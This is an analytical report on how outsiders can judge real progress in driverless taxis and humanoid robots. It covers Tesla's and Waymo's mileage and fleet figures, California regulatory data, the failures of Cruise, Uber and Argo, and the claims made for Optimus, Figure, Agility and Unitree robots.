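### The jump in the autumn of 2026

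In July, Tesla's head of AI told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without monitors and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, checked the crash reports that companies file with the federal road-safety regulator and found three a month from May to July involving Tesla robotaxis without monitors. These reports include minor collisions, so Tesla's statement may have been defensible, but a listener could easily have taken it to mean that there had been no incidents.

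Signs that the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors did not appear until August, seven months after Tesla started to remove them. Bonk (2026) was still cautious about this in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. On 3 September Tesla held an event in Austin for the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals, and announced that its robotaxis had passed one million miles without monitors. Dow (2026) noted in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that the total had risen sharply in six weeks.

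The mileage and the car counts then no longer seemed to match. On 22 September, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* that volunteers had seen only eight Tesla robotaxis carrying passengers in Austin in the past week, down from more than 100 at the start of the month. Lambert concluded that Tesla had put on a show for the launch and that its active fleet was no bigger than in June 2025.

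Tesla published its first robotaxi safety report in October, alongside its third-quarter results. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short Chinese news item, the report covered 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) of driving in seven US cities up to 18 October. In the last week of that period, the cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without monitors. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) puts Tesla's best week across all its markets at 558,000 miles.

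Musk said the race between Tesla and Waymo in Austin "was never a real contest". He was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average of 406,000 miles a week for April to June, the latest figure Waymo had published. Nationwide, Waymo was driving 3.9 million miles a week, about seven times as many as Tesla.

Tesla kept expanding its fleet in November. On the 17th it registered 200 Cybercabs, which brought its Texas total to 1,507 vehicles against Waymo's 1,321, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). In Dallas, Tesla's Model Y robotaxis had been running around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat since 11 November. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reported that Texas had 1,107 registered Cybercabs by the end of the month and that riders had logged 518 of them.

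On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous miles". Kothari could not establish whether the total included miles driven with monitors aboard. If all ten million were driven without monitors, Tesla must have added 6.9 million since 18 October, or about 1.1 million a week, almost twice its best week up to then. That pace is possible with so many new cars, but the total would be easier to explain if it included supervised miles.

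### How outsiders count the cars

Most of the independent figures come from Robotaxi Tracker, the website that grew out of McKanna's project. Its *Methodology*, last revised in April 2026, describes two ways of counting.

The first relies on sightings by volunteers, who submit a car's licence plate and a photograph. A moderator checks them before adding the car to the list. The list therefore contains very few false entries, but it misses any car that nobody has photographed, and the site warns that its totals "may significantly undercount the actual fleet size". The cumulative list can also overstate the number of cars now in service, since it may still include cars that Tesla has stopped using.

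The second method infers the number of working cars from waiting times. The site checks Tesla's app from fixed points around the city. If the app quotes three minutes at two points that are twenty minutes' drive apart, at least two cars must be in service, because one car cannot be three minutes from both. The site applies this test across all its points to get a minimum. For the upper figure, it calculates the smallest number of cars, placed at those same points, that could account for every waiting time. Its estimate is the geometric mean of the two figures, so bounds of 4 and 9 would give √(4 × 9) = 6.

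The calculation excludes points where the app shows "high demand" or no car. The estimate can therefore be too low when the service is doing well and most of the fleet is busy with passengers.

State registration has the opposite weakness. A registered car may be sitting in a car park. The figures that Lambert collected on 22 September show how far apart the measures can be:

| Measure | Tesla cars |
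|---|---|
| Registered in Texas | 476 |
| Registered and matched to a plate seen on the road | 265 |
| Seen in the previous 30 days | 179 |
| Seen carrying passengers in Austin in the previous 7 days | 8 |

The volunteers' spring counts were probably about right, judging by the mileage. Tesla reported 380,000 miles over 181 days from January to July, or about 2,100 a day. Each car in a fleet of 20 to 40 would have had to drive roughly 50 to 105 miles a day, which is believable for a service that was often unavailable.

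Tesla's mileage and fleet size figures stop being consistent in August. Tesla added 620,000 miles between 22 July and 3 September. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Cybercab launch coming next week*, put the fleet at about two dozen cars in late August. To cover that distance, 24 cars would have had to average 600 miles a day each, which would take 30 hours a day at a city speed of 20 miles an hour.

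Lambert's September count of eight cars fits the mileage even less well. Motorhead puts the driverless total at nearly two million miles by the end of September, so Tesla added roughly 900,000 after the Cybercab event, or more than 230,000 a week. Even if Tesla drove only a tenth of that weekly average in the week of the count, eight cars would each have had to cover over 400 miles a day. At the full average, the 179 cars seen in the previous month would each have covered a little under 200 miles a day.

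Lambert had noticed that ride videos became scarce in the same week and took this as further evidence that the service had shrunk. But the count of sightings also depended on people posting their rides, so the two declines were closer to one piece of evidence than two. Sightings would have fallen when Tesla's invited guests left Austin, whether or not the cars stopped running.

This cross-check relies on Tesla's own mileage, which Robotaxi Tracker cannot confirm because its mileage charts use the companies' reports. Tesla could be exaggerating, but that is legally riskier in a safety report than in a forecast, and the mileage would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the count of eight to be right. Comparisons between companies also require caution, because the site's growth chart uses volunteers' discoveries for Tesla and official announcements for Waymo.

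### Was Tesla being cautious?

Tesla's defenders can point out that its mileage without monitors grew about eightfold in under three months, from 380,000 in late July to 3.1 million by 18 October. Waymo took ten years to reach its first ten million autonomous miles, Kothari notes, and Tesla announced the same total 18 months after launch. Waymo began when the technology was far worse, so the comparison is weak evidence about which company is better, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Tesla's service was only ever a stunt.

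Tesla's defenders can also argue that a small fleet was the responsible choice. Musk told investors in the spring that safety validation was limiting growth and that robotaxis would not bring in material revenue in 2026. Tesla also said that large-scale deployment would wait for a rewritten version of its driving software, due in late 2026 or early 2027. These statements were unwelcome to shareholders, which makes them more credible than the forecast of 500 cars.

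Still, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is being cautious or its car isn't ready. A company will keep its monitors if the car is unsafe, or if it is safe but hasn't driven enough miles to prove it. But the monitors' presence throughout 2025 was evidence against the claim that the problem was essentially solved. Tesla could have removed them to meet Musk's dates, but it let the dates pass. Anyone who ignored the dates and looked at whether monitors were still in the front seats would have been right to expect little until the summer of 2026, and would then have had to change their mind quickly.

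A remote employee may be steering a car whose front seat is empty. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote employee was steering the Tesla, three of them since January. In four, the employee took over after the car had stopped or could not continue on its own. None of more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox described a remote employee driving at the time. Neither these crashes nor Tesla's mileage figures show how often its staff take over.

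The safety evidence is also weaker than either side suggests. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in cars without monitors by the end of September, about one for every 80,000 miles, and its headline calls the cars less safe than human drivers. That comparison is shaky because human drivers often leave small scrapes unreported. Tesla's report, as DoNews summarised it, listed no injuries over a distance in which human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes, but Motorhead lists a crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. The two accounts may rest on different definitions, but a forecaster shouldn't rely on the zero figure until somebody has reconciled them.

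Several forecasts about Tesla's driverless cars can be checked within weeks. Tesla plans to start Cybercab rides in Miami on 10 December. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, reports that Tesla may also deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year, though the customers would not yet be able to use them. In May, EVXL predicted that Tesla would not have 1,000 active driverless cars in Texas by 31 December, since reaching that number would have required a fiftyfold increase in seven months. Robotaxi Tracker now lists more than 1,300 Tesla vehicles across all cities, but some of these may be idle or still have a driver. EVXL could still be right, depending on which cars count as "active".

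## Which acts of self-driving companies came before real driverless service?

Tesla's use of safety monitors indicated its progress better than the dates Musk gave. Four older American programmes provide a broader test of whether a company's conduct indicates its progress: Waymo, General Motors' Cruise, Uber's self-driving unit, and Argo AI, a start-up funded by Ford and Volkswagen. Each attracted at least $1 billion and planned a large fleet, but only Waymo still carries passengers.

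| Company | Money | Largest fleet ordered or planned | First public rides without staff in the car | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About $3 billion in its first outside funding round (2020) | Up to 82,000 cars (2018) | October 2020 | Operates in 15 metropolitan areas |
| Cruise | More than $10 billion from General Motors by 2024 | 5,000 cars (2022) | February 2022 | Lost its California permits in October 2023 and its funding in December 2024 |
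| Argo AI | $1 billion from Ford (2017), $2.6 billion from Volkswagen (2020) | At least 1,000 cars on Lyft's network (2021) | Never | Closed in October 2022 |
| Uber's unit | $1 billion from outside investors (2019) | Up to 24,000 cars (2017) | Never | Went to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020 |

### Billions of dollars

The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, cites an estimate that venture capitalists had put more than $100 billion into autonomous vehicles by 2021. Ford pledged $1 billion to Argo, a self-driving company, when it was only a few months old. Volkswagen put in $2.6 billion, of which $1 billion was cash and the rest was mainly its own self-driving subsidiary. A ranking of companies by investment in 2020 would have put Argo about level with Waymo. Two years later Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo, it closed, and Ford wrote off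 $2.7 billion. Both carmakers turned to simpler systems that still need a driver.

A carmaker might spend these sums without expecting success. If it thought there was a 20% chance that self-driving taxis would destroy its business, a few billion dollars could be sensible insurance. A lack of investment is more useful as evidence, because it suggests that a company is not close to driverless service, which none of these companies got near cheaply.

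In 2018 SoftBank's Vision Fund made a more informative investment in Cruise, promising $900 million at once and another $1.35 billion when the cars were ready for commercial service. Cruise opened its cars to the public in February 2022, but SoftBank never made the second payment. The next month General Motors bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and invested the $1.35 billion itself. SoftBank may have doubted Cruise's prospects, or it may just have wanted cash after a bad year for technology shares. The promise of a second payment also gave Cruise a large financial reason to hurry, so its launch is slightly weaker evidence that the cars were ready.

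### Orders for "up to" 82,000 cars

In March 2018 Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguar I-Paces. The companies said Jaguar would build the cars in the first two years of production and that the cars could serve a million trips a day. Two months later Waymo announced an order for up to 62,000 Chrysler Pacifica minivans.

Waymo already had about 600 of the minivans. It never published how many more it took, but press counts of its whole fleet stayed in the hundreds until it retired the minivans in 2023, so the total was probably no more than a few per cent of the order. Waymo took a larger share of the Jaguars. Its spring 2026 recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Some were newer vans from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, so Waymo had at most about 3,800 Jaguars in service, or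 19% of the order. It will not get many more, because Jaguar stopped making the car in December 2024 (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

Uber announced a similar order in November 2017, for up to 24,000 Volvos. Four months later one of its test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber never ran a driverless service. The words "up to" meant that neither Uber nor Waymo had to buy the full number. The headline figure of such an order therefore commits a company to little more than a bare announcement would, even though it comes from a contract. Deliveries were a much better guide to driverless service. Waymo's fleet and service both stayed small for about six years after the orders.

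### Taking the employee out of the car

Running a car with no employee in it costs a company far more if the software is bad, because nobody aboard can prevent a crash. It is also hard to fake in front of paying passengers. Waymo took this step gradually in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona:

1. In April 2017 it invited members of the public to apply for free rides, with a safety monitor at the wheel.
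2. That autumn it began testing some cars with nobody in the driver's seat.
3. In December 2018 it launched a commercial service, Waymo One, but with safety monitors at the wheel.
4. During 2019 it gave a small group of approved riders some trips without staff.
5. In October 2020 it opened rides without staff to anyone in an area of about 50 square miles.

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public nearly three years after its first tests without a driver. Waymo One launched in between with a human monitor in the front seat, which was visible evidence that the technology was not ready. Someone who relied on that launch as a sign of readiness would have been almost two years too early.

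Even the real launch came long before wide use. Waymo opened its Phoenix service in October 2020 and was giving 50,000 paid rides a week three and a half years later, in May 2024. Oh reports in *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that it reached 500,000 less than two years after that. A forecaster who expected robotaxis to be common soon after the Phoenix launch would have been years too early, despite being right about the technology.

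In May 2022 Argo began driving in Miami and Austin with nobody at the wheel, though only its own employees could ride. Ford gave up on Argo five months later, saying that profitable self-driving cars at scale were still a long way off. The tests were decent evidence of technical progress, but Ford cared about when self-driving would make money.

### Cruise

Cruise is the hard case because it took its staff out of the cars and still failed. It began testing in San Francisco without anyone at the wheel in December 2020, later opened to the public, and then got permission to charge fares in June 2022. By September 2022 it had 100 robotaxis in the city and planned to have 5,000, according to The Conversation. That December it started services in Austin and in Chandler, the Phoenix suburb where Waymo had tested. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout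 San Francisco at any hour.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide and never brought the service back. It also later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

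The empty front seats in Cruise's cars were strong evidence that the cars could carry passengers around parts of San Francisco without staff on board, and they could. The empty seats were much weaker evidence that Cruise would be a big business by 2025, because that also depended on rare accidents, how its managers dealt with regulators, and how long General Motors would keep funding it.

Outsiders did have warnings about Cruise. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority complained that its cars stopped unexpectedly in traffic lanes, obstructed buses and drove into emergency scenes, and that technicians sometimes had to come and move them. In December 2022 the federal road-safety regulator began investigating reports of Cruise cars braking hard and becoming immobilised. In August 2023, a week after the state's approval, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the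 company to halve its fleet. City officials also complained about Waymo, so these warnings weren't conclusive, but they were a good reason to doubt Cruise's plan to have fifty times as many cars, even for someone who believed in the cars.

In November 2023, only after the suspension, The New York Times reported that Cruise's remote staff had been intervening every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, said that cars were getting remote help 2% to 4% of the time, and that some requests cleared up before anyone responded. Even by Vogt's account, the service needed more human help than passengers could see.

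### What California makes companies report

Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The DMV decides where a company may test and operate its cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry passengers. Waymo's recent expansion needed approval from both. The DMV approved a larger operating area in November 2025, and Waymo then asked the Commission, in *Advice Letter 0004*, to approve an updated passenger safety plan. The Commission let the expansion go ahead the following August.

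For years, the best-known public numbers came from the California DMV's annual disengagement reports. A company testing in the state had to report each time its self-driving system failed or the person at the wheel had to take over immediately for safety. Journalists divided each company's test miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

Cruise ranked far ahead of Waymo for 2022. It reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles, or one every 96,000 miles, compared with one every 17,000 for Waymo. Cruise lost its permits within a year of the reporting period.

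Chance can't explain the gap. If disengagements happen at random at a steady rate, Cruise's count of nine is consistent with a long-run average of roughly 4 to 17 over the same distance (a 95% range). Its underlying figure was therefore probably above 50,000 miles per disengagement, still three times Waymo's. Other rankings mostly reflected chance. In 2019 Baidu averaged 18,050 miles per disengagement and Waymo 13,219, but Baidu had only six disengagements, so its 95% range is about 8,000 to 49,000 miles.

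Cruise's lead was misleading because the companies themselves judged which takeovers had been necessary for safety and chose which roads to test on. A company could improve its score by repeating easy routes and worsen it by trying new software on difficult streets. The reports also covered only testing, so a company's miles no longer counted once its cars moved into commercial service.

Extremely bad scores were a warning sign, but outsiders might not see them. Days after the Tempe crash, The New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber was struggling to meet its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Waymo averaged about 5,600 miles per disengagement in California. The definitions differed, but not enough to explain the gap. Arizona did not require companies to report these figures. Uber had moved its test cars there in December 2016, after it refused to apply for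 a California permit and the California DMV revoked the cars' registrations. An outsider could have taken that refusal as a bad sign without seeing any of Uber's data.

The Commission's quarterly reports are more useful because they describe the service that passengers actually get. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, went through Waymo's figures for July to September 2026:

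| Waymo in California | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | About 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | About 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Average ride | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles |
| Collisions, however minor | 291 | 201 |

Waymo drove about 5 million more miles than in the previous quarter, and more than four fifths of the increase was empty driving. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that Waymo may have been spreading its cars less efficiently while its freeway service was only partly back. The data don't show which explanation is right, but a company's total mileage is a poor measure of how many rides it gives.

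Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per hundred rides or once every 200 miles. That looks far better than Cruise's rate of once every 2.5 to 5 miles, although the Cruise figure seems to include help that a car turned out not to need. The Commission has published data in this format only since the start of 2025, so nobody could have made this comparison while Cruise was operating.

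These reports can also correct outside estimates. Waymo gave about 2.55 million rides in all of California in July and August combined. In September, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) estimated that Waymo might be giving 4 million rides a month nationwide, starting from a figure of 1.4 million a month in the San Francisco area alone. The 1.4 million was probably for the entire state, which would make the national estimate much too high.

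Waymo's latest filing lists 6,298 census tracts, up from 1,796, but the public version omits the number of trips in each. Hubbard treats the larger area as a statement of intent because some of those tracts may have had no rides.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas, up from six in February. In September it gave a record 1,528,823 rides in California, or about 357,000 a week. It has missed, or is about to miss, several of its own targets.

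The clearest target is for rides. Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million a week by the end of 2026. In February its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said it would pass a million paid weekly rides in the US by then (Claims Journal, *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026*, 2026). Waymo reached 500,000 in late March. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, points out that a spokesperson was still saying "over half a million" on 17 November. It estimates that the true figure is between 550,000 and 700,000 and that a million by the end of the year is highly improbable.

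The California data support that range. Herger reproduces Bloomberg's count of at least 3,800 Waymo cars nationwide, including at least 2,100 in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo's California cars averaged about 170 rides each per week in September. If cars elsewhere were just as busy, Waymo would have been giving about 650,000 rides a week nationwide, but cars in newer cities are probably less busy. Waymo will therefore most likely finish the year at around 60% of its target.

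An outsider could have seen in February that even the market leader's forecast of a million weekly rides by December was optimistic. Weekly rides had grown by about 5% a month since April 2025, and reaching a million by December required about 9% a month.

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that Waymo had about 4,000 cars and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) attributed this to people familiar with the plans and said the company also wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026. Waymo's recall filings covered 3,871 vehicles in June and 4,488 in November, so the number grew about 3% a month. It would have to grow almost 12% a month to reach 20,000 on time.

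This plan is better supported than the 2018 orders were. Herger reports that Waymo expects to have imported 5,100 Zeekr vehicles by the end of the year, at an estimated $98,000 to $115,000 each, including sensors. The older Jaguars cost about $200,000 each. Hyundai says it will build "tens of thousands" of cars for Waymo. At the Zeekr price, 16,000 more vehicles would cost $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion, which Waymo can afford. But the US government has banned imports of Chinese cars with connected or autonomous software, and Chinese cars without it still face a 127.5% tariff, so the plan depends heavily on Hyundai.

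Waymo's funding is a mixture of strong and weak evidence. In February Waymo (2026) announced that it had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reported that Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, would supply $13 billion of that, so outsiders were risking only about $3 billion. In October Waymo borrowed $5 billion from lenders led by PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. It had sought $2 billion to $3 billion, and Octus, a credit-news service, reported that even this would have been among the largest loans on record to a company with negative operating earnings.

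Lenders have more reason than shareholders to worry about failure because their gains are capped. A lender that charges 10% on a one-year loan, and would lose everything if the borrower failed, needs about a 91% chance of repayment to break even (1 ÷ 1.1). A shareholder who could get back ten times the original stake needs only a 10% chance of success. Waymo's lenders could recover something by selling the cars, and they may expect Alphabet to step in, so their threshold is probably lower. The loan is good evidence that they expect their money back, but weak evidence about whether Waymo will have 20,000 cars.

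Waymo is also far from making a profit. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which contains Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million between July and September (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

Waymo has had to pull its cars off freeways twice in one year. It offered freeway trips to employees and guests before opening them to the public in November 2025 (Wessling (2025), *Waymo's highway driving sets stage for wider robotaxi expansion*). In May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones, and it suspended freeway rides for more than two months. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, from Roads & Bridges, reports that the resulting recall was the fleet's sixth, after others over problems such as flooded roads and stopped school buses.

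The fix failed in November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another appeared to try to get past a police traffic break. From 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reported. Waymo then also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, which the order did not require. Carrying passengers without staff is strong evidence that a company's cars can handle the roads they already serve, but experience on city streets evidently did not prepare Waymo's cars for freeway construction.

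### How much can four companies prove?

The likelihood ratios from these cases are unreliable, though easy to calculate, because only one company succeeded. All four companies had at least $1 billion and a plan for a large fleet, so those signals have a ratio of 1. Public rides without staff came before Waymo's success and before one of the three failures, which gives a ratio of 1 ÷ ⅓, or 3. A single different decision at Ford or General Motors would have changed that ratio. It would be 1.5 if Argo had survived long enough to open its cars to the public, and infinite if Cruise had never done so.

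The ratio of 3 also refers to long-term success. Public rides are close to direct proof of the narrower claim that a company's cars can carry passengers without staff. Investment and car orders, however large, were far weaker evidence of that.

Waymo and Cruise differed most in what they did after removing staff from their cars. Waymo ran its public service around Phoenix for about two years before it began carrying the public without staff in San Francisco. Cruise went from one city to three in ten months, while officials were still complaining about stalled cars in the first. Slow expansion may therefore be a better sign than fast expansion, at least early on, but this pattern comes from only two companies and is obvious only in hindsight. Tesla and Waymo will both be useful tests. Tesla took its robotaxis to two more cities three months after it started removing monitors in Austin. Waymo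 added nine metropolitan areas between February and October 2026, a much faster expansion than its earlier one, which looked careful next to Cruise's.

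## What have makers of humanoid robots promised, and what work do the robots do?

Volunteers could check Tesla's claims about its robotaxis because the cars drive on public streets. Humanoid robots have arms and a roughly human shape so that they can do jobs designed for people, but most of those jobs are inside factories and warehouses, where the public can't watch. Outsiders have to rely on what the maker and its customers say and on the documents the maker files when it sells shares. These sources often disagree.

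### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Elon Musk announced Tesla's Optimus robot in 2021, next to a person in a robot costume. The first two forecasts in the table come from Musk's public appearances, and Morris (2024) reported the third. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) collected the next three, and Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026) reported the last.

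| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | One walked on stage in September 2022 |
| April 2022 | First production in 2023, with luck | Prototypes only |
| April 2024 | Robots working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, and deliveries to other companies in 2025 | No deliveries; in June 2024 Tesla said two robots were doing factory tasks |
| June 2024 | 1,000 to 2,000 robots working in Tesla's factories in 2025 | None in "material" use by January 2026 |
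| January 2025 | About 10,000 built in 2025, several thousand of them doing useful things | Probably between a few hundred and 1,000 built; none in material use |
| January 2026 | Production to start before the end of 2026 | Started by October 2026 |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |

It is uncertain how many robots Tesla built in 2025, and Musk did not answer when asked on an investor call how many it had. *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (Quartz, 2025) cites a report by The Information that Tesla had built a few hundred by August. Two supply-chain sources told Fast Company Middle East that Tesla made close to 1,000 before production halted, and that it had bought parts for only 1,200. If the sources are right, Tesla bought parts for far fewer robots than Musk had told investors it planned to build, although it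 may have meant to order more later.

Musk told investors in April 2025 that Chinese export controls on the rare-earth materials in the robots' motors were holding up production, according to Fortune (2025). The controls could explain why Tesla built too few robots, but not why the hundreds it did build weren't doing useful work. Tesla's factories are the easiest place to put Optimus to work, since Tesla needs no sales contract and its own engineers are on site to fix problems. The fact that the robots weren't doing useful work even there was therefore strong evidence that they weren't ready.

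Tesla did better in 2026, when it kept its promise to start producing Optimus within the year. But *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), a Chinese article on the company's October report, points out that the report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or sales and left the robot's production capacity blank. Two weeks before Tesla's report, *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (Schurman, 2026) had described a much more definite goal. Musk told investors that the full rate of about 20,000 robots a week was at least a year away. He said Tesla still had to improve the hands and the AI, and make sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month.

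Those admissions were unwelcome to shareholders, so they deserve more weight than the earlier targets. The new delivery date deserves less weight, because the target for deliveries outside the company was about a year away in April 2024 and still more than a year away in October 2026.

### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure AI, a Californian start-up, announced a commercial agreement with BMW in January 2024. In February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that it had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for the carmaker. Del Rey (2025) reported in *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI* that a BMW spokesman described a much smaller operation, in which one robot at a time was practising picking up and placing metal parts outside production hours at the plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot began working on real cars around the end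 of March.

The robot then continued this work for most of the year. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robot ran for 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, working ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. BMW Group (2026) confirmed the number of cars. So Adcock had exaggerated in February, but the project was real.

Figure's numbers support BMW's description of one robot at a time. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks for a single robot. The robot loaded three parts per car, so it completed about 30,000 cycles, averaging 150 seconds each. BMW's line required 84 seconds per cycle. Some of the difference may be time the robot spent waiting or testing, but Figure didn't say how fast the robot actually worked. Figure also set targets of more than 99% correct placement and no human interventions per shift,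 but published no results for either.

BMW called the work a pilot. In June 2026 it brought in the next model, Figure 03, to sort parts from mixed containers into trolleys. A JPMorgan analyst who visited the plant said the robots were already active in its logistics, according to 李's *Figure 03上岗！宝马扩大部署人形机器人，承担更多高强度生产作业*. BMW's decision to use Figure's robots again is a good sign for Figure, but BMW chose a new task and did not announce that Figure 03 would take over loading metal parts. BMW is also testing a wheeled humanoid from another company, Hexagon, in Leipzig, according to The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026).

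### Paid work in warehouses

Agility, based in Oregon, has the best evidence of paid work. Its robot, Digit, lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) dates the companies' pilot to late 2023 and their paid multi-year contract to June 2024. In October 2026 GXO announced that it would use Digit at two more warehouses from early 2027.

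The amount of work is small, though. GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at the Georgia site. Even if Digit had moved them all in the first year of the contract, that would be about 400 per working day. A person moving two a minute would finish that many in under three and a half hours.

Agility also fell far short of its plans. In July 2024 it said it would roll out hundreds of Digits, and it planned thousands for the following year (Fortune, 2024). Its 2025 revenue was $1.78 million, according to 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026), which draws on Agility's filing with the US financial regulator. The filing gives an illustrative rent of about $102,000 a year for the next model, Digit 5. At that price, $1.78 million would rent 17 robots for a year. Older Digits may have been cheaper, but not cheap enough for Agility to have rolled out thousands. About 64% of the revenue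 came from related parties, meaning customers with close ties to Agility, such as large shareholders.

Agility reports more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5. The orders depend on the robot meeting agreed specifications, and 智东西 found that the buyer is a related party that will receive rights to buy Agility shares if it orders at least 1,000 robots. That makes the order much weaker evidence than GXO's decision to expand. The schedule has also slipped. In September Agility expected to launch Digit 5 by the end of 2026, though "launch" may have meant something less than general sales. By November it promised early access for some customers in the first half of 2027 and general sales by the end of that year.

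Agility Robotics' robot Digit has so far worked in enclosed areas, away from people. The company's co-founder Jonathan Hurst told investors that upcoming versions would work alongside people, according to *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026).

### Thousands of robots, few of them at work

Chinese companies have sold far more humanoids than their American rivals. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that Hangzhou-based Unitree sold 5,632 humanoids from 2023 to 2025 and shipped more than 5,500 in 2025 alone. It also reports that Unitree made a net profit of 278 million yuan in 2025 on revenue of 1.7 billion. Chinatechbite's *Unitree Going Public* reports that production of one Unitree model, the G1, has since passed 10,000 units.

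Most of these robots are not replacing workers. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that universities and research institutions are the main buyers of Unitree's humanoids, which have also performed in China's televised Spring Festival gala. Unitree's industrial customers, including power and oil companies, mostly use its four-legged robots to inspect dangerous sites.

A laboratory that buys a Unitree G1 to study walking can do so even if the robot can't do a job. Unitree's sales are therefore strong evidence that it makes good, affordable hardware, but very weak evidence that humanoids can do factory work. Unitree hardly claims otherwise, since it names universities, technology companies and developers as users of its robots (Unitree, 2026). Others make a mistake when they count its shipments in forecasts about labour. Deutsche Bank expects makers to ship nearly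 50,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026, but a forecaster would need to know who is buying them before drawing any conclusion about jobs.

### What a robot video leaves out

In January 2024 Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt. Viewers spotted an operator's hand at the edge of the picture, and Musk then said that the robot could not yet do this on its own. That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event, while people remotely controlled much of what the robots did.

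In remote operation, a person usually wears a headset and gloves or holds controllers, and the robot copies their movements. Completing a task this way shows that the robot's motors and hands are good enough for it, but not that its software is. Recordings of remote operation can also train the software, and Agility trains Digit partly in this way.

1X, a Californian company, made remote operation part of its product. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a home robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month. For chores that NEO couldn't manage, an owner could book a 1X employee to control it remotely, using its cameras to see. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, an operator controlled everything she saw it do. 1X was open about the arrangement. But its orders mainly show that some people will pay for a robot that relies on human operators. They would be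 evidence of autonomy only if 1X published how many chores NEO finished alone.

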